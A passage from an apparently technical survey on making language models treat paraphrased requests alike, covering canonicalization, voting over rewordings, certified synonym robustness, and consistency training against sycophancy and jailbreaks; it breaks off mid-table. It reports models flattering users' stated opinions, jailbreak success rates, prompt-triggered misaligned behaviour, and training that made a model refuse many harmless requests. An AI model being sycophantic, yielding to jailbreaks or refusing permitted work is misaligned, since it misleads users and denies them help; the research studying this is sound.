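Petrache and Trivedi prove that the sum is finite, provided that the length of the system's output grows no faster than some power of the length of its input. This needs proof because the blanks can hold strings of any length, so the sum has infinitely many terms. For a rule with one blank, there are at most nᴸ strings of length L, and the factor n^(−L) cancels this number. This leaves e^(−βL) times an average distance for each length. The distance is at most the combined length of the two sides, which grows no faster than a power of L, while e^(−βL) shrinks exponentially, so the sum converges. With several blanks, the length L can be divided among them in different ways, but the number of ways also grows only like a power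 of L.

The weights that keep the sum finite also make it forgiving towards long inputs. Choose β = 0.693, so that e^(−βL) is 1/2ᴸ. For a system that makes L mistakes on every filling of length L, the error is

1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + … = 2.

A second system obeys the rule up to ten words and makes L mistakes at each longer length L. Its error is 12/1,024, or about 0.012, less than one percent of the first system's. A smaller β gives more weight to longer strings, but whatever its value, failures beyond some length barely affect the error. Real requests are often hundreds of words long, so a low error by this measure would be weak evidence that a system obeys the rule on them.

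Edit distance would also be a poor choice for refusals. "I can help with that" and "I can't help with that" differ by one word but express opposite decisions, while two refusals may share almost no words. Petrache and Trivedi allow a different distance for each task, and a natural distance for a safety requirement would compare only the decision d in each reply.

For natural language, they expect that people can write down a handful of rules and that a program would have to learn the rest. They suggest borrowing methods from reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, and acknowledge that this would take a lot of computation. They ran no experiments. If someone supplied the rules, each one could directly produce new training examples, because it gives the correct output for a long input from the outputs for that input's parts.

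### Finding transformations in the statistics of text

The linguist Zellig Harris had proposed a way to discover such rules from the language itself. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* (2011) recounts that in 1968 he described an algebraic structure on the set of all sentences. Applying transformations one after another to a few elementary sentence forms produces all the other sentences.

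To find the transformations, Harris varied one word in a sentence form and ranked the resulting sentences by acceptability. For example, "The dog ate the bone" is more acceptable than "The idea ate the bone". The ranking is the same in the passive, where "The bone was eaten by the dog" is more acceptable than "The bone was eaten by the idea". When many words rank in the same order in two sentence forms, a transformation probably connects the forms.

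Harris's method comes closer than the other proposals to what is missing, because it looks for transformations without a list of paraphrases. People can usually judge whether a sentence sounds acceptable without stating its meaning, and a language model's probabilities might serve as a rough substitute for their judgment. But the ranking does not track meaning closely enough. "The dog did not eat the bone" is also more acceptable than "The idea did not eat the bone", so the criterion connects a sentence with its negation as readily as with its passive. *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch* claims only that forms with matching rankings use the same words in the same function "and possibly the same meaning". A safety requirement needs a stronger guarantee, since a model must not treat "You can take both drugs together" and "You can't take both drugs together" alike. Somebody would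 still have to sort the transformations the method finds into those that preserve meaning and those that change it.

### Groupoids

Most transformations of text apply only to some texts. In a group, they have to leave all other texts unchanged. A groupoid, which consists of objects and arrows between them, describes such transformations more directly. Every arrow has an inverse that leads back to its starting point, and one can combine two arrows only if the second begins where the first ends. A group is a groupoid with a single object.

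For text, the objects are texts, and each arrow is a reversible rewording of one particular text into another. There can be an arrow from "I'm happy to help" to "I'm glad to help" without one from "I'm glad to help" to "I'm jolly to help".

The averaging proof still works after this change. Suppose only finitely many arrows start at each text, and let F(x) be the average of f over the end points of all arrows that start at x. If an arrow h leads from x to y, then following h and then any arrow from y gives an arrow from x with the same end point. Because h has an inverse, this matches the arrows from y one-to-one with the arrows from x. The two averages therefore contain the same values, so F(x) = F(y). For averaging to work, a transformation needs an inverse but does not have to apply to every text.

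Describing paraphrase with a groupoid does not determine which texts mean the same. We can sort texts into any classes we like and draw exactly one arrow from each text to every member of its class, and the result is a groupoid. Its existence therefore has no consequences for language. A groupoid is informative only if a short list of rewriting rules generates all its arrows. Even then, there may be no general way to tell whether two texts are connected. Emil Post and Andrey Markov each proved in 1947 that for some finite lists of two-way rules, no program can decide in every case whether one string can be turned into another. The question may be decidable for paraphrase rules, but a list of those rules would not by itself give us a test.

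### Adding the missing inverses

Mathematicians have a standard method for adding inverses where there are none, and *A Rose by Any Other Name Would Smell as Sweet* (Mahadevan, 2025) applies it to language models. The paper starts from a category, which is like a groupoid except that its arrows need not have inverses. In one version, taken from earlier work, the objects are pieces of text, and an arrow from "I am flying" to "I am flying to San Diego" is labelled with the probability that the first continues as the second. "Charles Darwin wrote" and "Charles Darwin is the author of" are different objects in this category, but Mahadevan wants them to count as the same object because he thinks a model should give them the same next-token probabilities.

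His remedy is a category of fractions, which adds an inverse for each arrow in a chosen set, the weak equivalences, that ought to have inverses but lack them. The name comes from arithmetic. Doubling has no inverse among the whole numbers, since no whole number doubled gives 3. Fractions supply an inverse and keep different whole numbers different. But if we also add an inverse for multiplication by zero, all numbers become equal, because applying that inverse to both sides of 1 × 0 = 2 × 0 gives 1 = 2.

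Text is somewhere between these two cases. In the example of the poisoned dog, the complaint and the confession both turn into the same passive sentence. If we add inverses for both changes, we can go from the complaint to the passive and then to the confession, so the two become equivalent. Which sentences count as equivalent therefore depends on which arrows we invert, but the definition Mahadevan uses takes the set of weak equivalences as given and offers no way to find it.

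A route that runs forwards along some arrows and backwards along others is called a zigzag, and Mahadevan puts two objects in the same equivalence class if a zigzag connects them. His definition appears to allow every arrow in the category, however, and then the classes are far too large. "I am flying" leads to both "I am flying to San Diego" and "I am flying home", so these two mean the same. The problem is worse in the kind of category that he mainly uses, a Markov category, which is a general framework for probability. It contains a special object, the unit, and an arrow from every object to it, which represents discarding the object. Any two texts x and y then have the zigzag

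x → unit ← y

between them, and all texts end up in a single class. To avoid this, one has to restrict the zigzags to arrows between paraphrases, and so one has to know the paraphrases first.

Mahadevan also defines a groupoid for language models, but its objects are these equivalence classes, so it cannot be used to find them. His main theorem, for which he only sketches a proof, is that his Markov categories have the structure required for homotopy theory. He notes that the construction behind it does not work for categories in general, but does where texts already form a groupoid because they are paraphrases of each other.

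Homotopy theory, a branch of mathematics, treats two shapes as the same if the first can be gradually deformed into the second. A coffee cup and a doughnut count as the same because each has one hole. This is a problem when applied to language, because a chain of near-paraphrases is also a gradual deformation, like the one that led from breaking into a house to getting back into one's own. A theory that ignores gradual change will treat the two ends of the chain as the same unless there is a gap between them, but safety requires telling them apart. The mathematics could describe such a gap, but someone would have to decide where to put it.

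The Darwin example is also less clear, because its two phrases are interchangeable only when the title of a work follows. "Charles Darwin wrote" can continue with "to a friend" or "every morning", but "Charles Darwin is the author of" cannot, so a good model should give the two phrases different probabilities for the next token. The requirement should therefore apply to the title that the model names.

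Mahadevan says that his paper is a theoretical analysis and does not demonstrate a practical method. For practice he points to the nearest-neighbour language models that Khandelwal and colleagues introduced in 2020. Such a model stores its activations for many passages, together with the word that came next in each. When it meets a new text, it looks up the stored passages with the most similar activations and mixes the words that followed them into its own prediction:

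p = λ · p(neighbours) + (1 − λ) · p(model)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model alone gives *Bleak House* a probability of 0.20 after "Charles Dickens wrote" and 0.10 after "Charles Dickens is the author of". Suppose also that both phrases retrieve the same neighbours, which give it 0.40, and that λ is 0.25. The mixture then gives 0.25 after the first phrase and 0.175 after the second, so the gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.075. The gap closes completely only if λ = 1, which means the model's own prediction is ignored, and both phrases retrieve the same neighbours.

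## Averaging over rewordings or reducing them to one form at run time

A developer who can't build paraphrase invariance into a model can still use software to rewrite each request into a standard form before the model reads it, or to run the model on several wordings of the request and combine the answers. Both methods work at run time, when a request arrives, and neither changes the model's weights.

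### Canonical forms

Let c be a program that turns all the texts of a meaning class into one text, their canonical form. If x and y mean the same, then c(x) = c(y), and therefore

f(c(x)) = f(c(y))

for every model f. This invariance is exact, and it needs neither inverses nor closure. *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024) describes the same procedure for groups, with a further step that transforms the output back when the result should be equivariant.

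The guarantee depends on c, which can fail in two ways. It can send two wordings of one request to different texts, which the model may then treat differently. It can also send a harmful and a harmless request to the same text, so that the model has to treat them alike. For groups, *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning* (2024) proves that one can compute every invariant function from c(x) if and only if c sends inputs from different orbits to different outputs.

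A tester can measure how often c splits a class without running the model. If c gives the same text for 90% of the equivalent pairs in a test set, the model's decision rates can differ on at most the other 10%. To find out whether c merges classes, the tester needs pairs of requests that should get different decisions.

Some inputs have no single canonical form. Suppose that a pair of numbers and its negative count as the same input, so c must choose either (−1, 1) or (1, −1) to represent both. Suppose also that swapping the two numbers in the input must swap them in the canonical form. Swapping (−1, 1) gives (1, −1), which counts as the same input, so the canonical form must stay the same. But the second requirement means that the form must change, so c can't satisfy both. *A Canonicalization Perspective* proposes keeping both forms and averaging the model's output over them. Ambiguous text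 may need similar treatment. For example, a program that used German as its standard form could keep both the "du" and the "Sie" version of "Can you help me?"

### A language model as the rewriter

No known program computes c for ordinary language, so developers use a language model to approximate it. In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)* (2023), Weston and Sukhbaatar have a model rewrite its input without the irrelevant parts and the user's opinions, then answer the rewritten text. According to *A Dialectic Pipeline for Improving LLM Robustness* (2026), this worked better than answering directly when factual questions, mathematical word problems and longer writing tasks contained such material.

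*Ask Don't Tell* (Dubois, Ududec and colleagues, 2026) tested a narrower rewriting, which turns a user's statement into a question. The study used 40 debatable yes/no questions, such as "Is al dente pasta preferable to soft pasta?", and ten non-question versions of each, ranging from a plain statement to a firm conviction. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 replied to all of them, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded the replies for sycophancy. Scores were close to zero for the questions and higher for the other versions, rising as the user sounded more certain.

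The study then compared four ways of handling the statements. The estimates below come from its statistical model. They have no natural unit, and lower numbers mean less sycophancy.

| Treatment of the user's statement | Estimated sycophancy |
|---|---|
| Answer it as it stands | 1.13 |
| Answer it with an instruction not to be sycophantic | 0.51 |
| Rewrite it as a question and answer, all in one context | 0.16 |
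| One model rewrites it; another sees only the question and answers | −0.55 |

The two-model version comes closest to a canonical form, because the answering model never receives the original statement. When one model does both steps, the user's opinion is still in its context and can influence the answer. Even a separate rewriter can preserve the user's opinion. It may turn praise of soft pasta into "Is soft pasta better than al dente?" and praise of al dente into "Is al dente better than soft pasta?", so the order of the options still shows the user's preference. Dubois and colleagues measured average sycophancy, not whether opposite opinions led to the same answer, so their result doesn't show how often this happens.

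A rewriter also has to decide what is relevant. In the request about the migraine drug, it should drop "I have a feeling it's a bad idea" but keep "My neurologist thinks it's a bad idea". If it drops both, the answering model cannot recover the neurologist's warning, and the loss may go unnoticed.

Free rewriting also often turns different wordings into different texts. A form with fixed fields makes this less likely. For the migraine request, the fields could be the condition, the share of patients the drug helps, who recommended it and what the user wants to know. "Works for 60%" and "does not work for 40%" then both become "60" in the same field. But such a form has no place for "I am pregnant" unless its designer included a field for it, and a general field for other information brings back free wording.

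### Rewriting mathematical statements

Mathematics suits run-time methods much better, because software can check both the rewriting and the answer. In *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?*, Olejniczak, Dimitrov and colleagues (2026) studied language models that write proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics that accepts a proof only if every step is valid. They found that these models, called provers, are sensitive to trivial changes in the statement they are asked to prove, such as the order of terms.

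A Lean proof consists of tactics, commands that change what remains to be proved. One tactic can replace the assumption x > 1 with the weaker assumption x > 0. This is sound, because whatever follows from x > 0 also follows from x > 1. But x > 1 doesn't follow from x > 0, which also allows x = 0.5, so the tactic has no inverse and tactics don't form a group.

Olejniczak and colleagues describe them with a rewriting category. Its objects are mathematical statements, and an arrow leads from T to T′ if some sequence of tactics turns T into T′. Applying those tactics and then following a proof of T′ therefore proves T. Two statements count as equivalent only if arrows lead both ways. This is stricter than Mahadevan's zigzags, which would connect any two statements that lead to a common third one.

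The definition still depends on which tactics one allows. Any two provable theorems imply each other, so if every valid argument counted as an arrow, 2 + 2 = 4 would be equivalent to Fermat's Last Theorem, and nobody expects a prover to find them equally easy. One has to restrict the arrows to steps that keep the problem recognisably the same.

The category gives two requirements for a prover. One is proof equivariance, which concerns the proofs themselves. Suppose a tactic t leads from T to T′. When the prover begins a proof of T with t, it should write the remaining steps with the same probabilities as when it starts from T′. For example, if 20% of its attempts at T begin with t, and 5% of all its attempts at T consist of t followed by the steps r, then it should write r in 5/20 = 25% of its attempts at T′.

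Success invariance is the weaker requirement. It means only that s(T) = s(T′) for all equivalent T and T′, where s(T) is the probability that an attempt at T succeeds.

Some provers choose one tactic at a time, based only on the current proof state. They satisfy proof equivariance automatically, because the state after applying t is the same as if they had started from T′. The property no longer holds when a search program with a limited budget selects which states to explore. Provers that generate a whole proof at once take the statement as text input and satisfy neither requirement, but they are easier to train and often stronger.

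A canonical form would restore success invariance only for some equivalences. Computer scientists often compare programs or formulas by applying rewriting rules until none applies. If each rule preserves meaning, two expressions with different meanings never reach the same final form. But Olejniczak and colleagues point out that equivalence in programming languages and logic is largely undecidable, so a computable set of rules will generally leave some equivalent expressions with different final forms.

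### Dividing attempts among wordings

Instead of reducing statements to one form, Olejniczak and colleagues use several forms at once. Their rewriting ensemble has a budget of N attempts and proceeds in three steps:

1. Produce K rewritings T₁, …, T_K of the statement T.
2. Let the prover make N/K attempts at each.
3. If Lean accepts a proof of any of them, convert it into a proof of T. Otherwise report failure.

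If the attempts are independent, the probability of success is

1 − E[(1 − s(T₁))^(N/K) · … · (1 − s(T_K))^(N/K)],

where E is the average over the possible choices of rewritings.

Take a theorem with two wordings, one that the prover solves in half of its attempts and one that it never solves, and a budget of eight attempts. If it spends all eight on one wording picked at random, it succeeds with probability

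½(1 − 0.5⁸) + ½ · 0 = 0.498.

With four attempts on each wording, the probability is

1 − 0.5⁴ · 1⁴ = 0.9375.

The second number is also the same whichever wording the user supplied. However, a user who supplied the good wording would have had a higher probability, 0.996, if all eight attempts had used it.

Two propositions support the method in general. One states that equivalent statements approach the same probability of success as the number of rewritings, and of attempts at each, grows without limit. It assumes that the program will eventually produce every rewriting it can produce from T, whether it starts from T or from any equivalent statement. The result is weaker than it looks, because the limiting probability is 1 if the prover has any chance with one of the rewritings and 0 otherwise. As Olejniczak and colleagues acknowledge, unlimited attempts at the original statement also succeed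 whenever s(T) is above zero, so the ensemble can be useful only when the number of attempts is limited.

The other proposition covers finite budgets. It assumes that every arrow has a counterpart in the opposite direction, and that the wordings' success rates are independent draws from one distribution, so nobody can predict which wording will suit the prover. Dividing the same budget among more wordings then never lowers the expected probability of success. Suppose a theorem has very many wordings, half with a success rate of 0.5 and half with a rate of 0. With eight attempts, all on one random wording, the expected probability of success is only 0.498, because half of the wordings never succeed. Dividing the eight attempts equally among two wordings raises it to 0.718, among four to 0.847 and among eight to 0.900.

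The assumption about independent draws fails if the original wording tends to be better than its rewritings. The experiments suggest that it often is.

### Results on miniF2F-rw and other benchmarks

To measure how far provers are from success invariance, Olejniczak and colleagues built miniF2F-rw from miniF2F, a collection of 488 competition-style problems in Lean. GPT-5.4 proposed 5 to 15 rewritings of each problem, such as replacing x² + 4x + 4 < 20 with (x + 2)² < 20. The researchers removed rewritings that made a problem needlessly complicated or partly solved it. They then obtained Lean proofs that each remaining rewriting was equivalent to the original, which left about 5,700 statements.

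They compared four ways of allocating a fixed number of attempts: all on the original, all on one random rewriting, split equally among eight rewritings from the collection, and split equally among the original and seven rewritings generated at run time. To generate those seven, Lean applied mostly reversible rules from its mathematical library, and the program kept the statements to which the prover assigned the highest token probabilities. The table gives the percentage of problems that each of three provers solved.

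| Prover, part of the benchmark, attempts | Original | One random rewriting | Eight stored rewritings | Original and seven new ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, validation, 8 | 78.4 | 71.1 | 77.2 | 79.7 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2, test, 64 | 66.8 | 64.8 | 68.8 | 67.6 |
| Goedel-Prover-DPO, test, 64 | 59.0 | 56.4 | 59.9 | 57.1 |
| Goedel-Prover-SFT, test, 64 | 57.8 | 55.2 | 57.4 | 57.6 |

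In every comparison, provers did worse on a random rewriting than on the original. With eight attempts per problem, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 lost 7.3 points on the validation problems and 2.0 on the test problems. The researchers attribute the difference to developers having used the validation problems to select models. Provers that write out informal reasoning first were less sensitive to rewriting but not invariant. Goedel-Prover-V2, for example, solved 58.9% of the original test problems on the first attempt and 56.0% of the rewritten ones.

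The ensemble nearly always beat a single random rewriting, but it did not always beat the original. It never improved Goedel-Prover-SFT's results, and with newly generated rewritings it worsened Goedel-Prover-DPO's results on the test problems. When a prover already does better on the original wording, each attempt on another wording takes the place of one that was more likely to succeed.

The largest gain came on Ineq-Comp, a benchmark of inequalities and transformed versions of them. With 64 attempts, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 solved 37.3% of the transformed problems on its own and 45.5% with the ensemble. The ensemble lowered its score on the untransformed inequalities from 66.7% to 64.7% and barely changed it on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems (23.1% to 23.2%). So the ensemble helps mainly when a problem is awkwardly worded. In some cases the prover failed in all 64 attempts at the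 original and succeeded in all 16 attempts at a rewriting.

*EvolProver*, a prover whose training data included rewritten problems, solved 34.0% of the transformed inequalities with 32 attempts. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with the ensemble solved 40.8%. These are different models, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

### Without a proof checker

In these experiments, Lean certifies both that a rewriting is equivalent to the original and that an answer is correct. Ordinary language has no such check for either.

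Rewording is easier in ordinary language than in Lean. Olejniczak and colleagues give the example of "What is the capital of Germany?" and "Which city in Germany is the capital?", where an answer to one can serve for the other. In Lean, a proof about n + 1 may fail for 1 + n until someone adapts it. But when a language model rewords a request about medicine or break-ins, only another fallible judge can check that the meaning is the same.

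The lack of a check on answers matters more. The ensemble can accept any successful attempt because Lean rejects all the bad ones. The same rule would be dangerous for refusals. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 95% of the time under each of eight wordings. If the software returns any reply that isn't a refusal, the user gets help with probability 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%, instead of 5%. Without a checker, the software has to combine the answers another way, usually by averaging or majority vote.

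### Voting over paraphrases

Let F(x) be the average of f over the paraphrases that a rewriter produces from x, where f is, for example, the probability of refusal. How far F can differ between two wordings x and y depends on how much their paraphrases overlap. For each text z, take the smaller of the probabilities of producing z from x and from y, and add these up to get the overlap. Then

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ 1 − overlap.

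If x leads to the texts A and B with equal probability, and y leads to B and C, also with equal probability, the overlap is 0.5 and the two averages can differ by at most 0.5. They differ by 0.5 if the model always refuses A and never refuses C. The bound is zero only if both wordings lead to the same paraphrases with the same probabilities. A perfect canonical form is a special case in which every wording of a class leads to the same text.

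In practice, people use a handful of paraphrases. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) had language models label texts and took a majority vote over several wordings of the instructions. On one set of tasks, average agreement rose from 0.71 with a single wording to nearly 0.9 with five and 0.95 with ten. The paper warns that the labels did not necessarily become more correct.

Voting over rewordings strengthens whichever answer is already more common. If a model answers correctly under 60% of all wordings, a majority vote over five independently chosen wordings is correct 68% of the time, but if it answers correctly under only 40%, the vote is correct 32% of the time. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) compared models' results on original questions with a majority vote over paraphrases, and for GPT-4.1 the share of each of three labels changed by less than three percentage points.

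Most research on voting repeats the same prompt, which removes chance variation between runs but not a mistake caused by the wording. Its results are still useful as a warning about majorities:

- On a benchmark of legal safety questions, *SafeLawBench* (2025) found that voting improved 18 of 20 models, though models with low accuracy might not benefit.
- On 198 hard science questions, *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that voting did harm on 56.6% of the questions for one family of small models and 65.7% for another. Strong agreement was not a sign of a correct answer.
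- For agents that take many steps, *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found a gain of at most two points, because an early mistake tends to send every run the same wrong way. Answering only when three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three of four models, but left over a third of the questions unanswered.

The last result suggests passing a request to a person or a more careful procedure when its paraphrases get different answers. For refusals, the developer also has to choose how many paraphrases must trigger a refusal before the system refuses. Refusing when even one does gives attackers fewer openings than a majority vote, but it also turns away more harmless users. Near the border between harmful and harmless requests, some paraphrases will differ enough in meaning to deserve a different decision, so the vote will combine answers to different questions.

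### Certificates for listed synonyms

Neither voting nor a language model as rewriter tells the developer what happens on a wording that nobody has tried. Since 2019, researchers have obtained such guarantees for a limited kind of change, the replacement of words by synonyms from a list. For a sentence x, let S(x) be the set of all sentences that one can make by replacing any of its words with listed synonyms. The classifier is certified at x if

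f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in S(x).

Like a tester's fixed list, S(x) contains rewordings of only one original, so it needs no inverses or closure and doesn't lead to chains of near-paraphrases.

S(x) can be too large to check one sentence at a time. With five synonyms for each of 20 words, it contains 6²⁰ sentences, or about 3.7 quadrillion. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) instead uses interval bound propagation, which computes lower and upper bounds on each activation, layer by layer. Suppose a classifier's score is 2u − v, a positive score means "harmless", and the listed synonyms keep u between 1.0 and 1.2 and v between 0.5 and 0.9. The score then lies between 2 · 1.0 − 0.9 = 1.1 and 2 · 1.2 − 0.5 = 1.9, so no combination of synonyms can change the label. In a deep network the ranges can become too wide to prove anything, so the researchers train the network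 to keep them narrow. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) used the same technique for synonyms and for changes to single characters.

*SAFER* (2020) needs no access to the network's internals. It randomly replaces words with synonyms, takes a vote over the network's predictions for the resulting sentences, and uses the vote statistics to bound how much any listed substitution can change the result. This made it possible to certify predictions from BERT, a larger language model of the time. On film reviews, 87.35% of BERT's labels were both correct and certified.

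*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to GPT-3.5, using only the model's answers. It keeps some of a sentence's words at random, replaces the others and takes a majority vote. The proof again uses overlap. If three of a sentence's ten words are kept, a single changed word has a 0.7 probability of being replaced. When it is replaced, the original and the changed sentence lead to the same text, so the probability of a label can differ by at most 0.3. With two possible labels, a label with more than 80% of the votes is therefore safe against any single change. Two changes could shift the probability by up to 0.53, so even a unanimous vote would not be guaranteed to hold.

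To certify more changes, Wang, Jin and colleagues multiply the possible shift by a factor between 0 and 1 that represents how stable the answers are after the replacement, so the guarantee depends on how well this factor is chosen. The proof also seems to require that the replacements don't depend on the words they replace, but the program looks for synonyms of those words. And the certificates apply to a shortened text from which a language model has removed less important words, so a synonym in the full text could change which words it removes.

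With these reservations, the program used 1,000 altered versions of each input and certified an average of 1.58 changed words for short film reviews, 3.51 for news items and 1.16 for mathematical word problems.

The certificate is also too broad because, as defined, it covers any replacement of that many words, not just synonyms. A certified label for "It works for 60% of patients" would have to stay the same for "It works for 6% of patients". Restricting replacements to listed synonyms avoids this if the lists are good. *S-GBT* (2026), a method for text classifiers, builds each word's list from the words with the nearest vectors. Opposites such as "increase" and "decrease" often have similar vectors because they occur in similar sentences, so people would have to check the lists before using them for a safety requirement.

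## Training a model to answer alike with and without the change

Rewriting and voting cost extra runs on every request. Consistency training moves the cost to an earlier stage: it changes the model's weights, so that the model answers a changed prompt as it would have answered the original. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, use it against two kinds of change, a user's stated opinion and adversarial text that gets a model to answer harmful requests. The basic procedure has four steps:

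1. Collect clean prompts, such as "What is 2 + 2? (A) 5 (B) 4".
2. Make a changed version of each, for instance by adding "I think it's A".
3. Have the model answer the clean prompts. For harmful requests, discard every pair where it did not refuse.
4. Train the model to give the same answers to the changed versions.

The target answers come from the model in training, so nobody has to write them and they can't be out of date. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 90.3% to 66.4%. When they trained it on its own answers instead, it scored 89.1%.

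### What each method compares

All the methods minimise some version of

loss = average of d(q(x), q(x′)),

where x is a clean prompt, x′ a changed version, q the thing that should stay the same and d a measure of difference. If training could move both sides freely, a model could bring the loss to zero by treating all prompts alike. Four of the six methods below prevent this by computing the clean side with the original model and holding it fixed.

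Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), which Chua and colleagues introduced, compares output tokens. Let y₁, …, yₙ be the tokens of the model's clean answer. Then

loss = −Σ log p(yᵢ | x′, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁).

Suppose the clean answer is the single token "B". If the model gives "B" a probability of 0.2 when the user suggests A, the loss is −log 0.2 = 1.61. Raising the probability to 0.9 reduces the loss to 0.11.

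Activation consistency training (ACT), by Irpan and colleagues, compares activations:

loss = average of ‖h(x′) − h₀(x)‖²,

where h₀ comes from the model before training. The average covers all layers, but only the tokens at the end of the prompt that both versions share. Comparing at every position made training unstable. The activations for text before a cue don't depend on the cue in any case, since each token draws only on earlier ones. Before training anything, Irpan and colleagues tested the idea by copying activations from the clean prompt into a run on the changed one. The small model Gemma 2 2B then resisted the user's wrong suggestion 86% of the time, compared with 49% normally. Copying them at one layer only gave 65%.

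Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, added two methods that work on parts of a layer. The attention step of a layer consists of several heads, each with its own weights on the earlier tokens. Attention consistency training (AttCT) compares these weights by their Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move away from their common average. After attention, a small network called an MLP processes each token separately. MLP consistency training (MLPCT) compares the numbers inside it by their angle:

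loss = average of 1 − cos(m(x′), m₀(x)).

The MLP's own weights stay fixed, so the model can reduce this loss only by changing what attention passes on.

Rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), by Imran and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning. For each question, the model answers many times with the cue and many times without it. Let p be the share of answers that match the cue when it is present, and p₀ the share when it is absent. A single answer to the cued prompt earns

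reward = −(p − p₀)(y − p),

with y = 1 if the answer matches the cue and 0 if it doesn't. If p = 0.75 and p₀ = 0.25, an answer that matches the cue earns −0.5 × 0.25 = −0.125 and any other answer earns −0.5 × (−0.75) = 0.375, so the model learns to give the cued answer less often. Once the rates are equal, every answer earns zero. This comes closest to the requirement that a refusal be as likely for x′ as for x, because it compares probabilities of a decision and leaves the wording free.

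*Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) puts a classification question into several formats and trains towards the label the model gives for more than half of them, so it uses no clean prompt. If the model calls a film review positive under three of five formats, training raises the probability of "positive" under all five. A second loss pulls the model's predictions for the less confident and dissenting formats towards the average of its predictions for the most confident formats in the majority. When no label has a majority, the method skips the question.

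### Results on opinions, attacks and formats

On four Gemma models, BCT raised the share of questions on which the model resisted a user's wrong suggestion by 9.6 to 12.8 percentage points, and ACT raised it by 11.2 to 15.1. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had less room to improve, rose from 86.0% to 89.2% with BCT and to 86.7% with ACT. Accuracy on MMLU without any suggestion changed by at most 2.5 points.

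The results on adversarial prompts are more mixed. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Irpan and colleagues report these rates:

| Measure | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeed, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Attacks that succeed, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

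BCT stopped nearly all the attacks in ClearHarm, but the model also began to refuse about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. That figure comes from only 105 requests, and they were written to look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. Every training pair in this experiment had a refusal as its target, and a model can learn to produce those targets partly by refusing more in general. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding harmless examples would correct this, but they left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

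Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B in three ways and tested each version on four problems to see whether training against one problem helps with others. The sycophancy index is 1 for the untrained model. Frustration, on a scale from 0 to 10, is how distressed the model's replies become when a user keeps rejecting its answers. The last column gives the extra compliance that a second kind of attack produces.

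| Trained against | Sycophancy | Attack success | Frustration | Extra compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 | 52% |
| Sycophancy (MLPCT) | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 | 34% |
| Adversarial prompts (BCT) | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 | 34% |
| Frustration (BCT) | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 | 40% |

Training against frustration made attacks far more successful. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging, which suits an impatient user but not a dangerous request. In the third row, training against adversarial prompts more than halved sycophancy but didn't reduce the success of the attacks it was meant to stop. Irpan and colleagues had used BCT on the same model to cut attack success on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0%, so the outcome seems to depend heavily on training details.

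Researchers sometimes fine-tune a model on harmful examples under a system prompt that describes the bad behaviour, so that the model behaves badly only under that prompt. But a near-paraphrase of the prompt can also trigger the behaviour. Gautam and colleagues used BCT to train three such models to answer with the prompt as they did without it. Misaligned answers fell to nearly zero under the prompt and also became rarer under paraphrases of it.

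Hejabi and colleagues tested their method on 11 datasets with 4 to 15 prompt formats each. Agreement between formats rose by 11.62% on average, and F1, a measure of correctness, rose by 8.94%. An earlier method, swarm distillation, which pulls all formats towards their overall average whether or not they give the majority answer, slightly lowered agreement and raised F1 by 1.40%. Training on the majority vote alone raised F1 by 8.36%, nearly all of the new method's gain, so the majority was evidently right more often than not on these datasets. Where the majority is wrong, this training would teach the model the error, whereas a vote at run time leaves the model unchanged.

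### Correct cues lose their influence too

The tests of sycophancy so far used only wrong suggestions, so a model could do well on them by ignoring all suggestions. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) checked for this in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B with BCT, ACT, AttCT and RMCT on the same 1,213 multiple-choice questions. A suggested answer, such as "I believe the answer is B", came before each question, and 239 of the suggestions were correct.

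All four methods made both models less likely to follow a wrong suggestion. Before training, such a suggestion misled Gemma on 49% of the new questions it answered correctly without a cue. After training, the rate was between 9% (RMCT) and 26% (AttCT). For Llama, it fell from 56% to between 4% (RMCT) and 35% (BCT). The improvement carried over less well to five other types of cue. BCT left Llama's average on these unchanged, and it made both models easier to mislead with an argument for a wrong option. Such arguments misled Llama on 51% of questions before training and 74% after.

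To compare correct and wrong cues fairly, Gupta and colleagues used questions that a model answered wrongly without a cue, both before and after training. Before the answer options, they added a cue for either the correct answer or a different wrong one. The first two columns of figures show how often the model gave the cued answer before and after training. The last three columns use questions that the original model answered correctly without a cue. They show how much of its tendency to follow a wrong cue disappeared after training, for each cue position.

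| Model and method | Follows correct cue | Follows wrong cue | Reduction, cue before question | Reduction, cue just after options | Reduction, cue at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
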